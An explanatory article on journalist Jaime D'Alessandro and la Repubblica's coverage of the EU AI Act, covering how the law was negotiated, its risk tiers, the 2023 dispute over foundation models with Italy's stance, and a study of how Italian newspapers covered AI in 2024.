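# Jaime D'Alessandro's coverage of the EU AI Act for la Repubblica

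## The journalist, the newspaper and the law

Jaime D'Alessandro is an Italian journalist who has covered technology for la Repubblica, one of Italy's largest daily newspapers. The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, EU lawmakers debated it through 2023, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Italy's government took a side in the final negotiations, so the law was domestic news for an Italian newspaper as well as news from Brussels.

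### A technology journalist at la Repubblica

Few public sources outside la Repubblica document D'Alessandro's career. One is *Talks on tomorrow* (2018), an event notice from KDD Lab, a data-mining laboratory in Pisa, which introduces D'Alessandro as la Repubblica's journalist and an expert on technology and digital culture. On 9 November 2018 D'Alessandro moderated a panel on artificial intelligence and mobility at H-Farm, a business campus near Treviso. The panellists were the director of Audi Italia, a manager from IBM Italia and the sociologist Francesco Morace. D'Alessandro's newspaper ran the series jointly with H-Farm.

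The other trace is a byline on the newspaper's website. In March 2019 the site advertised its science, environment and technology supplement on a page headed *RScienze, i dialoghi con l'assistente (virtuale)*. The related articles include one by D'Alessandro, "L'occhio italiano che vigilerà sulla salute della Terra" ("The Italian eye that will watch over the Earth's health"). Its subject was presumably PRISMA, the Italian observation satellite launched a few days before.

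Both items suggest a broad technology beat that already included AI in 2018. But they are old, and neither shows what post D'Alessandro held during negotiations on the AI Act, or whether D'Alessandro or a colleague in Brussels covered the law.

### What can be read, and why so little

A dozen searches under D'Alessandro's name turned up no article, recorded talk or reprint on the AI Act. This is only weak evidence that D'Alessandro didn't write about it, because la Repubblica's back issues are hard to search.

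The best account of the difficulty of searching la Repubblica's past coverage is Carrer and Chiusi (2026), *La rappresentazione mediatica dell'IA in Italia*, a study of AI coverage in four Italian dailies for the digital-rights group Hermes Center. All four newspapers require a subscription to use their online archives. A subscription to Il Sole 24 Ore, the business daily, let the researchers browse a digital archive by day, page and article. At la Repubblica they found no digitised archive of past print issues, only the ten issues before a reader's subscription began. They therefore went through the pages by hand at the Biblioteca Braidense, a public library in Milan, and they warn that this method makes it easier to miss things.

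Carrer and Chiusi also left out the newspaper's supplements and everything that appeared only online. This matters more for D'Alessandro than for most reporters because the one byline above is on a page about a supplement. Web articles are also hard to trace, since editors change headlines and pages drop out of search results. Carrer and Chiusi do not mention D'Alessandro in their chapter on la Repubblica, but it covers only May to July 2024, after the negotiations had ended. Settling the question would also require the 2023 issues, including their supplements, and a good deal of time in Milan.

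### A product law and how the EU made it

The AI Act began as product regulation. The Commission's draft of April 2021 extended to software a method that EU law already used for toys, lifts and medical devices. Under this method, the maker checks the product against a set of requirements, documents the evidence, attaches the CE mark and may then sell it anywhere in the single market. Most duties fall on the provider, the company or body that develops an AI system and places it on the EU market. Fewer fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The duties are heavier or lighter depending on what the system is for.

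In *Lo Stato deve dotarsi di tecnologie*, an interview with Ruffilli (2026), the legal scholar Giovanni De Gregorio says the AI Act began by regulating the risks of products and services and came to protect rights as well. The final text still shows both aims, with bans on certain practices alongside conformity checks similar to those for products such as lifts.

A Commission proposal becomes law only if both the European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, made up of national ministers, agree to it. Each works out its own version. Negotiators from both then meet the Commission in a trilogue, a closed negotiation that settles a common text, and Parliament and Council vote on the result. Reporters cannot attend, so they depend on leaked drafts and on what participants choose to tell them, which makes it easy for each government to describe the talks in its own favour.

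The AI Act's final trilogue took more than 36 hours of negotiation, according to Solaini (2023) in the Catholic daily Avvenire. The newsletter Legge Zero, in *AI Act*, described a marathon spread over three days. When it ended, the European Commission (2023), in *Soddisfazione della Commissione per l'accordo politico sulla legge sull'intelligenza artificiale*, welcomed a "political agreement", an accurate term because the negotiators' deal was not yet law.

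- 21 April 2021: the Commission proposes the law.
- 14 June 2023: Parliament adopts its negotiating position.
- 9 December 2023: the Commission announces the political agreement, after talks that ran late into the previous night.
- 13 March 2024: Parliament approves the final text.
- 21 May 2024: the Council adopts it.
- 1 August 2024: the Act enters into force.

Parliament's two votes are easy to confuse because newspapers could call either one an approval. The June 2023 vote only opened the talks with the Council. Writing the next day in *Intelligenza artificiale e diritti individuali a perimetro ancora incerto*, the jurists Finocchiaro, Paolucci and Pollicino (2023) counted 499 votes in favour. They compared Europe's hurry to regulate AI to a gold rush and warned that not all of it was gold. The literature also differs on the date of the Council's adoption. Carrer and Chiusi date the final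 approval to 24 May 2024, three days after the Council voted.

Under the 2024 text, the AI Act's rules apply in stages after its entry into force, with the bans starting in February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025 and most of the rest in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems.

### Four products, four tiers

The Act sorts uses of AI into tiers by the harm they can do. For example, a software company in Turin might develop and sell a service that scores people on their social behaviour, a tool that screens CVs, a customer-service chatbot and a spam filter. The company would be the provider of all four, and each would fall into a different tier under the text adopted in 2024.

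The scoring service is illegal, at least in the form most people have in mind. Article 5 bans rating people over a period of time on their social behaviour or personal traits if the score leads to worse treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to what they did. If the company turned people's social media posts and quarrels with neighbours into a score, and a landlord used it to reject them as tenants, both would be breaking the law. The Commission's first draft aimed this ban at public authorities, and the final text extends it to private companies. The Act permits ordinary credit scores built from repayment records but treats them as high-risk.

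The same article prohibits several other practices, including manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, the exploitation of people's age, disability or poverty, and the indiscriminate scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. Employers and schools may not use AI to read emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may not use live facial recognition in public spaces, except in a few listed situations, such as searching for a missing person. A prohibited system must be kept off the market and out of use, and no paperwork can make it lawful. Violations carry a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one.

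The CV tool is high-risk, and this is where most of the Act's machinery sits. A system can enter the high-risk tier by two routes. It may be a safety component of a product that already needs an outside inspection under EU law, such as a medical device, or be such a product itself. Or its use may appear in Annex III, a list covering eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
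- employment
- essential services, such as credit and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

The Act's list of high-risk uses explicitly includes filtering job applications. The Act exempts some listed systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, such as a program that sorts incoming applications by file format. But it never exempts a system that profiles people, and ranking candidates by their CVs is profiling.

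Before the first sale, the Turin company must set up a process for finding and reducing risks, and check its training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. It must write technical documentation, make the software keep logs, and give customers clear instructions. The tool must be adequately accurate, robust and secure, and a person must be able to oversee and overrule it. The company then carries out a conformity assessment, which for employment software involves no outside inspector. After that it signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. Once the tool is on the market, the company must monitor it and report serious incidents.

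An employer who buys the tool must also follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that the system is in use. If the employer rejects an applicant based on the tool's output, the applicant can, in many cases, demand an explanation of the tool's role in the decision. Fines for breaching the high-risk duties go up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover.

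The Act mainly requires the company to design the chatbot so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Providers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text must mark the output in a form that software can detect, and whoever publishes a deepfake must disclose it. Publishers, including newspapers, must label AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. These transparency duties come on top of the Act's other rules, so if the company rebuilt its chatbot to interview and score job applicants, the high-risk rules would apply as well.

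The spam filter stays largely unregulated. It needs no assessment, registration or notice to users. The company must still ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough, a duty that applies across the tiers. It may also sign up to a voluntary code of conduct. Data-protection law continues to apply.

The legal text is less clear than this summary suggests. It is hard to tell, for example, when a score leads to treatment "out of proportion" or how accurate a system must be. Capacci, Galli and colleagues (2024), in *Il nuovo regolamento europeo sull'IA*, accept that AI needs some regulation but call the text long, tortuous and very hard to interpret. They compare it to a *legge delega*, an Italian statute in which parliament lays down principles and leaves the government to write the actual rules. The comparison is fair for the high-risk tier, where much of the practical content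 depends on technical standards and Commission guidelines that did not exist when the European Parliament voted. Two days after that vote, Razzante (2024), in *Intelligenza artificiale, arrivano le regole. Ora si capirà chi le applica*, questioned how far anyone could apply the rules and who would enforce them. The Act divides enforcement between national authorities, which police the tiers, and the Commission, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models.

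### Where ChatGPT did not fit

This sorting depends on knowing what a system is for. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, a year and a half after the Commission's proposal, and it had more than 100 million users within about two months. The model behind it had no particular purpose, and people used it to write code, translate, summarise and chat. In 2021 researchers at Stanford University had coined the term *foundation model* for a large model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks.

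The Turin company shows why this was awkward for the 2021 draft. It could build its CV tool, its chatbot and its spam filter on a single language model rented from an American developer. The developer declares no specific use, so the model falls into no tier. But the company must meet every high-risk duty for the CV tool, including accounting for the quality of training data it cannot inspect. One option is to leave all the duties with the company, on the grounds that only the business closest to the use knows the setting in which harm might occur. The other is to move some of them to the developer, who alone knows what went into the model.

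The proposal was still before Parliament when ChatGPT appeared, so lawmakers could reopen the question without starting again. The Council had agreed its own version in early December 2022, days after the launch, with a loose provision on general-purpose AI that left the details for later. Parliament's position of June 2023 went further, adding duties for developers of foundation models. The final law uses the term *general-purpose AI model* for roughly what the 2023 debate called a foundation model, and it regulates the developers of these models separately from the four tiers. Disagreement over these rules nearly prevented a deal. By November 2023, according to L'Indipendente's *La norma europea sull'intelligenza artificiale inizia a essere in dubbio* (2023), France, Germany and Italy were among the countries pressing to exempt generative models from the strictest rules.

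## The 2023 dispute over foundation models and Italy's position

France, Germany and Italy opposed rules that Parliament had written into its position of June 2023. Parliament wanted anyone who put a foundation model on the EU market to meet the same duties, whatever customers later did with the model. The developer would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and document any that remained. It would have to check its training data for bias, test the model thoroughly, limit the model's energy use, write instructions for companies building on it, and register the model in an EU database. Developers of generative models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, would also have to guard against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

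Brando Benifei, an Italian from the Partito Democratico, was one of the two members who steered the law through the European Parliament. His *La costruzione dell'AI Act* (2025) describes the law's purpose as reaffirming a European model of governance founded on fundamental rights. His party was in opposition in Rome, so the Italian argument about the Act was partly domestic.

### How the talks stalled

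Parliament's list made little distinction between OpenAI and a small start-up. Spain, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2023, proposed a tiered approach with stricter requirements for more powerful models. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) described early progress on this plan, then a reversal in November under pressure from domestic AI companies.

The negotiations changed course on 10 November, at a technical meeting meant to work out the details. France, Germany and Italy were the most influential of the countries that pressed for the exemption there. According to L'Indipendente, their objections echoed those of business lobbies, which wanted the law to regulate the final use of a model but not its development.

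The three governments then put their position in a joint paper. On 19 November Euractiv (2023) reported that they wanted codes of conduct without a sanction regime. Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation* quotes their phrase, "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The phrase was partly contradictory, because developers would have had to publish a model card, a document describing how a model works, what it can do and where it fails, but would have faced no penalties at first. Governments could have added sanctions later if developers kept breaking the code.

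The governments said they opposed "un-tested norms" for the most capable models, such as GPT-4, and did not want paperwork to stifle innovation in a critical sector, as Briganti (2023) reported for the Italian news agency ANSA. France and Germany also had companies to protect. Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg were building their own models and hoped to compete with American companies. Italy had no comparable developer, so its motives are less clear. Its industry minister, Adolfo Urso, hosted the French and German ministers in Rome on 30 October to discuss a common industrial policy on AI, and Italy may have valued this alliance as much as the exemption.

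The Commission tried to rescue the talks with a compromise. It kept the tiers but weakened the duties, and did not satisfy everyone. Another technical meeting on 27 November, nine days before what negotiators hoped would be the last trilogue, ended without progress on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

### Regulating the use or the model

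France, Germany and Italy argued in their paper that the risks of AI lie in its applications and not in the technology itself. This is a serious argument. If the Turin company from the previous section runs its spam filter and its CV tool on the same model, a duty on the model burdens both, although only the CV tool can do much harm and the Act already had rules for it. Rules for models would also have fixed in law safety tests that engineers were still inventing, which is presumably what the governments meant by untested norms.

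Much of the technology industry agreed. On 27 November a group of associations complained that the proposals for models had diverging and unclear scopes and definitions, in a statement published by DOT Europe, a Brussels lobby for internet companies. Their complaint about definitions had some basis. MediaLaws' *Paving the path towards general purpose AI systems regulation*, a legal comparison of the Parliament and Council texts, notes that people sometimes used "general purpose AI system" and "foundation model" almost interchangeably.

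The most detailed Italian reply came from the country's AI researchers. In an appeal dated 26 November, *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi*, Giannotti, Pedreschi, Bengio and colleagues (2023) asked the Italian government to "continue" working for clear rules for these models. The wording was diplomatic, since news had broken a week earlier that the government had signed a paper against such rules. The main Italian associations for AI, computer vision and computational linguistics signed the appeal, as did the FAIR foundation, which runs a large research programme funded by Italy's post-pandemic recovery plan, and well over a hundred individuals, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley.

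The researchers argued that without rules for the companies that make the models, small and medium-sized European firms would all be in the Turin company's position, answerable for models they do not control. They listed possible problems with those models: undisclosed training data, bias, unpredictable errors, ease of use for disinformation, and answers that nobody can properly explain. A firm that builds on a model cannot fix most of these. Since a few large companies, mostly from outside Europe, make the models, regulating them would protect the many firms that use their work. The signatories wanted the rules to be light but certain. They considered model cards and voluntary codes insufficient because nobody can punish a breach, and said experience had amply shown this, but gave no examples.

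The strength of this reply depends on what the Turin company can fix by itself. It can run thousands of CVs through its tool to check whether women rank lower than equally qualified men and, if they do, adjust the ranking or withdraw the product. But it cannot inspect the training data, and it has to test again if the developer changes the model. In principle the company could demand this information in its contract, but a small customer has little leverage over OpenAI. The researchers gave no figures for what upstream rules would cost or save, and developers would probably pass some of the cost on to customers. Still, it seems cheaper for one developer to document a model once than for thousands of customers to guess separately at what it contains.

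Small firms were not united behind the three governments either. *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023), an open letter from AI4People, a European forum on AI ethics, cited the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents 45,000 businesses, as supporting regulation of foundation models, though its members may not all have agreed. AI4People also accused France, Germany and Italy of representing non-European interests. That accusation oversimplifies, because the European developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha also stood to gain from an exemption for all foundation models, but the large American developers would have benefited most.

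Amnesty International objected on human-rights grounds. On 29 November its secretary general, Agnès Callamard, urged the three countries not to undermine the Act and called the choice between innovation and regulation a false dichotomy (ANSA, *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act*, 2023).

### The December agreement

The final trilogue opened on the afternoon of Wednesday 6 December. Disagreement over foundation models had blocked the talks for a month. After 22 hours, the negotiators had an agreement in principle on these models but were still stuck on police uses of AI, according to *22 hours not enough* (Baccini, 2023). An unsigned Italian account, Creatori di Futuro's *Ai Act, sulle regole per l'intelligenza artificiale raggiunto l'accordo in Europa*, called the outcome a victory for Parliament because the rules on models would be binding.

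Negotiators did not settle the rules on policing until late on Friday night. Parliament had wanted a complete ban on live facial recognition in public, and governments wanted broad exceptions for security. Benifei said afterwards that some governments, "including the Italian one", had wanted more freedom to monitor and profile citizens but had been blocked. He was both a negotiator and a political opponent of the Italian government, so his account is hardly neutral. By contrast, Amnesty said the EU had in effect approved "dystopian digital surveillance", in a statement carried by ANSA's *EU reaches historic agreement for world's first AI rules* (2023).

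La Repubblica's coverage of the agreement included an interview by Pier Luigi Pisa with Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who teaches at the Gregorian University in Rome and was the only Italian on the UN's advisory body on AI. A Portuguese translation dates the interview (Pisa 2023) to 10 October, evidently a slip for 10 December, since the two discuss the finished deal. Pisa raised the governments' main worry, that strict rules might leave Europe less competitive than the United States. Benanti answered that Europeans cannot let a product into their market without first assessing its risks, and should accept it if some technology arrives late as a result. He expected American companies to comply because they need European customers, and gave Microsoft as an example. He most liked that the law gives citizens a way to appeal, for instance over the handling of their biometric data.

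The interview is clear on bans and rights but barely covers the dispute over models. Pisa did not ask about the joint paper, although Benanti sat on the committee preparing Italy's AI strategy for the government. Two statements about the law are also imprecise. Pisa said the Act prohibits emotion-recognition technology but did not mention that the ban applies only in workplaces and schools. Benanti said the American companies had two years to adapt, whereas the final text gave developers of new general-purpose models one year from the Act's entry into force.

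### What developers have to do

The final law kept two levels of duties. The first applies to every general-purpose model on the EU market and has four parts:

- The developer must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request.
- Companies that build the model into their own products must receive enough information to understand its capabilities and limits.
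- The developer needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect the wishes of rights holders who have opted out of text and data mining.
- It must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, following a template from the Commission's AI Office.

The training-data requirement is weaker than the early reports suggested. Creatori di Futuro told readers to expect a list of the materials used for training, but the Act requires only a summary, which is much less detailed. Even with this weaker requirement, France still had doubts about the balance between transparency and trade secrets when the 27 governments approved the text in February 2024, according to ANSA's *EU countries reach agreement on AI* (2024).

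Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its parameters, architecture and instructions for use, are exempt from the first two duties. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. The exemption gives less protection than the Italian researchers wanted. If the Turin company builds its CV tool on such a model, it can examine the parameters but gets only a summary of the training data. These rules do not cover models that a company uses only for research or prototyping, before any release.

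The second level covers models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks that come from the most capable models and could spread across the EU. Developers must evaluate these models, including by deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks they find. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect both the models and the computers they run on against theft and sabotage. The open-source exemption does not apply to these models. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* points out that in November France and Germany had proposed a single category of model under self-regulation. The Act went against them by adding a second category and by making the rules for the first binding.

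### The compute threshold

Someone has to decide which models belong to the second level. The Act presumes that a model does if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, that is, additions and multiplications of the kind computers use for decimal numbers. Developers can estimate the total before training starts, with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

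Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it is trained on. To make a prediction for each token, the model uses every parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards to correct the parameters takes about twice as many operations, which brings the total to six per parameter per token.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a little under two thirds of the threshold, so the presumption does not apply. With 400 billion parameters and the same data, the figure is 3.6 × 10^25, more than three times the threshold. Both examples are close to models that Meta released in 2024. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

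This test gives a number without first requiring agreement on what "dangerous" means. But computing effort is only a stand-in for ability, since better data or a better training method can make a smaller model as capable as a larger one. The rule of thumb also overstates the effort for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, unless one counts just the active ones. The Act addresses some of these problems. A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and it can change the threshold.

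The threshold was also politically useful. By outside estimates, GPT-4 was above it when the negotiators agreed on it, while the models Mistral had released were well below. France and Germany could therefore accept binding rules whose heaviest obligations would, for the moment, fall on American companies.

### From the deal to enforcement

Masnada and Natale (2024), lawyers at Hogan Lovells, welcomed the agreement in January 2024 but thought much work remained on foundation models. One reason was that the Act states the duties in general terms and leaves the detail to a code of practice. This brought back something like the codes the three governments had asked for, except that a developer that declines to sign must show in some other way that it meets the legal duties.

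The drafting of the code of practice reopened the dispute. In March 2025 Benifei and other members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission that a draft favoured Big Tech and overturned the legislators' intent, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). When the finished code appeared that July, Benifei and the Irish member Michael McNamara called it a compromise and a "first level of protection", according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*, but it was not yet certain that the major developers would sign. Most did, including OpenAI, Google and Mistral, but Meta refused.

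The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not fine anyone for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or take it off the market. It can also fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These formal powers go well beyond the joint paper, which proposed codes without sanctions.

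Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a company that adapts someone else's model takes on a model developer's duties only if it changes the model substantially. The Commission's indicative test is whether the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing effort of the original training. For the 70-billion-parameter model above, that threshold would be 2.1 × 10^24 operations, far beyond the Turin company's means. The company would still have high-risk duties for its CV tool.

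### Italy's own law

After the deal, Alessio Butti, the undersecretary responsible for digital policy, said at a 2024 event covered by Il Sole 24 Ore that the Italian government very much shared the AI Act's vision. The Italian Parliament then passed its own general AI law, *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025), which came into force on 10 October 2025. The law's first article promotes correct, transparent, responsible and people-centred use of AI, and provides for oversight of AI's economic and social risks and its effects on fundamental rights.

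Law 132 does not reopen the dispute over foundation models. It requires courts and officials to interpret its provisions in line with the AI Act, and it states that it creates no obligations beyond the Act's for AI systems or general-purpose models. Most of its additions are in areas that the EU left to national law. The law made it a crime to spread a harmful deepfake of someone without their consent, punishable by one to five years in prison. It also requires children under 14 to have a parent's consent to use AI services. Lawyers and other professionals must tell clients when they use AI, and judges remain responsible for decisions in court.

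The law also names the authorities that apply the Act in Italy. The national cybersecurity agency can carry out inspections, while the Agenzia per l'Italia digitale, the government's digital agency, handles notifications and supervised trials, according to the magazine Panorama. The government set aside one billion euros for start-ups and smaller companies in AI, cybersecurity and related technologies. Critics found the text too generic and expected the real rules to come from later government decrees.

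One of those decrees dealt with the issue behind Benifei's 2023 accusation against the government. In June 2026, Ruffilli reported in La Stampa that the government's text limited live biometric recognition to 15 days and required authorisation. De Gregorio, the legal scholar Ruffilli interviewed, considered the decree fully in line with the AI Act's stated aim of promoting people-centred AI.

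## Adoption in 2024 and what la Repubblica printed

The agreement of December 2023 still needed approval from the governments and Parliament, and at first that approval looked uncertain. France led the objections, insisting that Europe must not fall behind in AI as it had with the internet and social platforms. According to Briganti (2024), France still had the support of Italy and Germany, its partners in the joint paper, weeks after the deal. The three governments gave way in early February, when the ambassadors of all 27 member states approved the text.

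Parliament then adopted the Act on 13 March, by 523 votes to 46 with 49 abstentions. Benifei said companies and institutions would need support during the transition, because the rules would not bind them right away (quoted in Baccini 2024, *Innovation, transparency, and risk*).

The Council's vote on 21 May completed the adoption process, and reporters could now give readers dates. *The world's first artificial intelligence legislation will be fully in place by 2026* (Baccini, 2024) listed six months for the bans, nine for the codes of practice and 36 for high-risk systems. The last figure contradicts the headline, because 36 months from August 2024 is August 2027. The Act set two deadlines for high-risk systems. AI built into products that already need an outside inspection, such as medical devices, had 36 months, but uses on the Annex III list had only 24. The Turin company's CV tool was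 on that list, so anyone planning by the longer deadline would have been a year late.

When the Act entered into force on 1 August, the European Commission published a Q&A for the public. The Commission described the law as the first of its kind in the world and said it protected health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law and the environment (European Commission, *Intelligenza artificiale*, 2024). The following January, L'Indipendente's more critical *Ciò che resta dell'AI Act dopo il passaggio delle lobby* (2025) argued that initially clear provisions became steadily more complicated on the way to the final text.

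### Counting articles in four newspapers

The best evidence of what la Repubblica's print readers learned about AI that summer is a study Carrer and Chiusi published in July 2026. They collected 563 items from the print editions of four dailies chosen to span the Italian political spectrum. They had planned to follow a full year of coverage, to May 2025, but access to the archives made this impractical, so they capped each newspaper at about 212 items and accepted periods of different lengths.

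For each item they recorded the date, section, page, format, headline, byline and keywords, and the companies and institutions it named. They also wrote a short summary to identify its main frame, such as productivity, regulation, the threat to jobs or surveillance. They took their definition of a frame partly from the political scientist Robert Entman, who describes framing as making some aspects of reality more prominent in a text to promote one view of what the problem is, who caused it and what to do about it. An article about the Turin company's CV tool could use the same facts to present it as a faster way to hire or as a new source of discrimination.

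| Newspaper | Period in 2024 | Items | Items per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corriere della Sera | 1 May to 3 July | 200 | 3.1 |
| Il Sole 24 Ore | 1 May to 31 July | 211 | 2.3 |
| Il Giornale | 1 May to 15 August | 97 | 0.9 |
| la Repubblica | 1 May to 31 July | 54 or 56 | 0.6 |

The number of la Repubblica items is uncertain because the chapter heading gives 54 and the text 56, while only 55 fits the overall total of 563. Carrer and Chiusi assume a period of 60 days for Corriere, which would make 3.3 items a day, but the dates they give span 64 days.

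These discrepancies don't change the ranking. Corriere's total includes many short notices, but nearly six in ten of its items are full articles. That is about 1.8 full articles a day, three times la Repubblica's rate for items of every kind.

La Repubblica's main pages probably carried less about AI. The researchers read the newspaper by hand in a Milan library, without a searchable archive, which could have lowered its count. But they also read Il Giornale on paper, in a library in Udine, and found more there, although it has only 32 pages. For la Repubblica to match Il Giornale's rate, they would have had to miss about 28 articles, a third of the true total, which seems a lot.

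D'Alessandro's name does not appear in the study, but D'Alessandro may still have written some of the articles, because Carrer and Chiusi published the bylines only as counts of men and women. Their coding sheets should show whether D'Alessandro wrote any of the articles from these three months.

### A newspaper suspicious of technology companies

La Repubblica treated AI as a matter of power more than the other three newspapers did. In its headlines, it followed the American antitrust investigations into Nvidia and Microsoft and warned of an AI "oligopoly". Carrer and Chiusi describe the newspaper's outlook as critical anthropocentrism, meaning it put human beings first and presented AI as a political choice more than a technological inevitability. Corriere and Il Sole 24 Ore were more willing to describe AI as something businesses had to adopt.

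The most dramatic example had little to do with AI. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airports, hospitals and banks. La Repubblica covered the outage as a story about Europe's dependence on American infrastructure, and reported that Microsoft, Google and Amazon controlled 67 percent of the cloud. Sara Scarafia interviewed Evgeny Morozov, a critic of Silicon Valley, under a headline that called governments slaves of Big Tech. If the sample includes such articles, fewer than 55 of its articles dealt mainly with AI.

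D'Alessandro had covered the power of platforms for la Repubblica before the Commission proposed the AI Act. On 10 January 2021, two days after Twitter permanently banned Donald Trump, the newspaper ran an interview with Sreenath Sreenivasan, a former head of digital strategy at Columbia University and the Metropolitan Museum. D'Alessandro (2021), in *Dovranno oscurare anche le dittature Questa sarà la vera sfida*, presented him as an expert on technology and a close observer of American society. The headline means roughly "They will have to black out dictatorships too, this will be the real challenge", where "they" evidently refers to the platforms.

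In 2024 la Repubblica's criticism also matched its publisher's interests. On 25 July Agcom, the Italian communications regulator, ruled that Microsoft owed la Repubblica's publisher, the Gedi group, about 791,000 dollars for reproducing the group's journalism on Bing in 2021 and 2022. The newspaper covered the case at length. It also gave full pages in its culture section to Scarlett Johansson's complaint that a ChatGPT voice sounded like hers.

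All four newspapers tended to treat the risks of AI as hypothetical and its benefits as real. The main exception was copyright, where they had money at stake. Charlie Beckett of the London School of Economics told Carrer and Chiusi that news publishers around the world see AI partly in terms of its opportunities and dangers for their own business.

La Repubblica wrote much less about what governments do with AI. It covered Meta and Google's exploitation of personal data but hardly treated state surveillance as a subject of its own. This was a serious gap for readers trying to understand the AI Act, because police use of facial recognition had been the last big dispute in the December talks. The critics it quoted were mostly prominent intellectuals, such as the economist Daron Acemoğlu and the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo. It rarely quoted workers or campaign groups directly.

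### The law in the background

Carrer and Chiusi found no real debate about the AI Act in any of the four newspapers. Articles seldom explained what the law required or what it would mean for companies and citizens. When they mentioned it, they usually presented it as an obstacle for European innovators or as red tape to cut. The same newspapers also published calls for unspecified "rules" on AI, although the EU had just adopted a law with more than a hundred articles.

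In 200 items from Corriere, the researchers recorded the keywords "regulation" and "rules" a combined 22 times, "ethics" nine times and "AI Act" seven times. Corriere preferred to cover other initiatives, such as the certification mark for ethical companies that Giorgia Meloni proposed at the G7 summit in June, or a business association's 152 pages of guidelines. In Il Giornale, Massimo Restelli mocked the EU for congratulating itself on an attempt to cage AI. Il Sole 24 Ore came closer to explaining the law with a 1 July article on how human oversight and transparency could prevent abuses of AI at work.

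La Repubblica referred to the Act much less explicitly than other newspapers in the sample. Carrer and Chiusi give no count for it, but they describe two lines of comment. Some articles credited Europe with having regulated AI and urged it to become a "player" as well as a "referee" by building the technology too. Another argued that AI would bring more benefits without limits. Its headline, "Le regole affrettate non frenino l'IA" ("Hasty rules must not hold back AI"), called the rules hasty, although the Act had taken three years to negotiate. Readers would not learn from either line of comment that an employer using a CV-screening tool would have to tell the applicants.

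This does not prove that la Repubblica ignored the law. The sample starts on 1 May 2024, after the arguments over foundation models, the December agreement and Parliament's vote. Pisa's interview with Benanti, for example, was nearly five months old by then. Only the Council's vote, which was close to a formality after the ambassadors' unanimous approval, and the law's publication in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July remained. A newspaper could have covered the negotiations thoroughly and still have had little to add that summer.

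Carrer and Chiusi obscure this point by describing their period as the months after the Act entered into force. That happened on 1 August, but their sample of la Repubblica ends on 31 July. The Council's statement, quoted in LaLIST's *Artificial intelligence (AI) act* (2024), confirms that they also date the final approval three days late. The error barely affects their results, but anyone using their date to find la Repubblica's report on the vote would open the wrong issue.

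The missing supplements are a bigger problem, because la Repubblica's weekly business supplement, Affari&Finanza, or its Friday magazine, Il Venerdì, could have run a long explanation of the Act. Carrer and Chiusi mistakenly list Il Venerdì among Corriere's supplements. They acknowledge that their findings apply only to the main print editions.

Their own views probably influenced what they noticed. The Hermes Center campaigns for digital rights, and the Open Society Foundations supported the study. Carrer writes about state surveillance and Chiusi has published a book on AI at borders, so they unsurprisingly stress how little the newspapers wrote about either subject. Those interests do not affect the article counts, but choosing a main frame takes more judgement, and they report no test of whether a second person would have classified the articles the same way. Still, they cite research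 that found a similar tilt in the Swiss, German, British and American press, with more attention to progress and economic effects than to ethics.

### How the timetable changed

EU policy soon reflected, at least in part, the view that the Act was red tape. Carrer and Chiusi see a connection from the newspapers' treatment of the law to the September 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, and then to the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that the Commission proposed in November 2025. They do not show that Italian newspapers influenced the report or the package, and industry had been making the same complaints in Brussels since 2023.

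The Commission proposed that the duties for high-risk systems begin only after it had confirmed that technical standards and other support were ready, instead of on fixed dates. Companies would then have six months to comply for uses on the Annex III list and twelve months for AI in regulated products. Even if the standards were still not ready, the duties would begin by 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and by 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The Turin company could therefore have up to 16 months more for its CV tool than the Act had given it.

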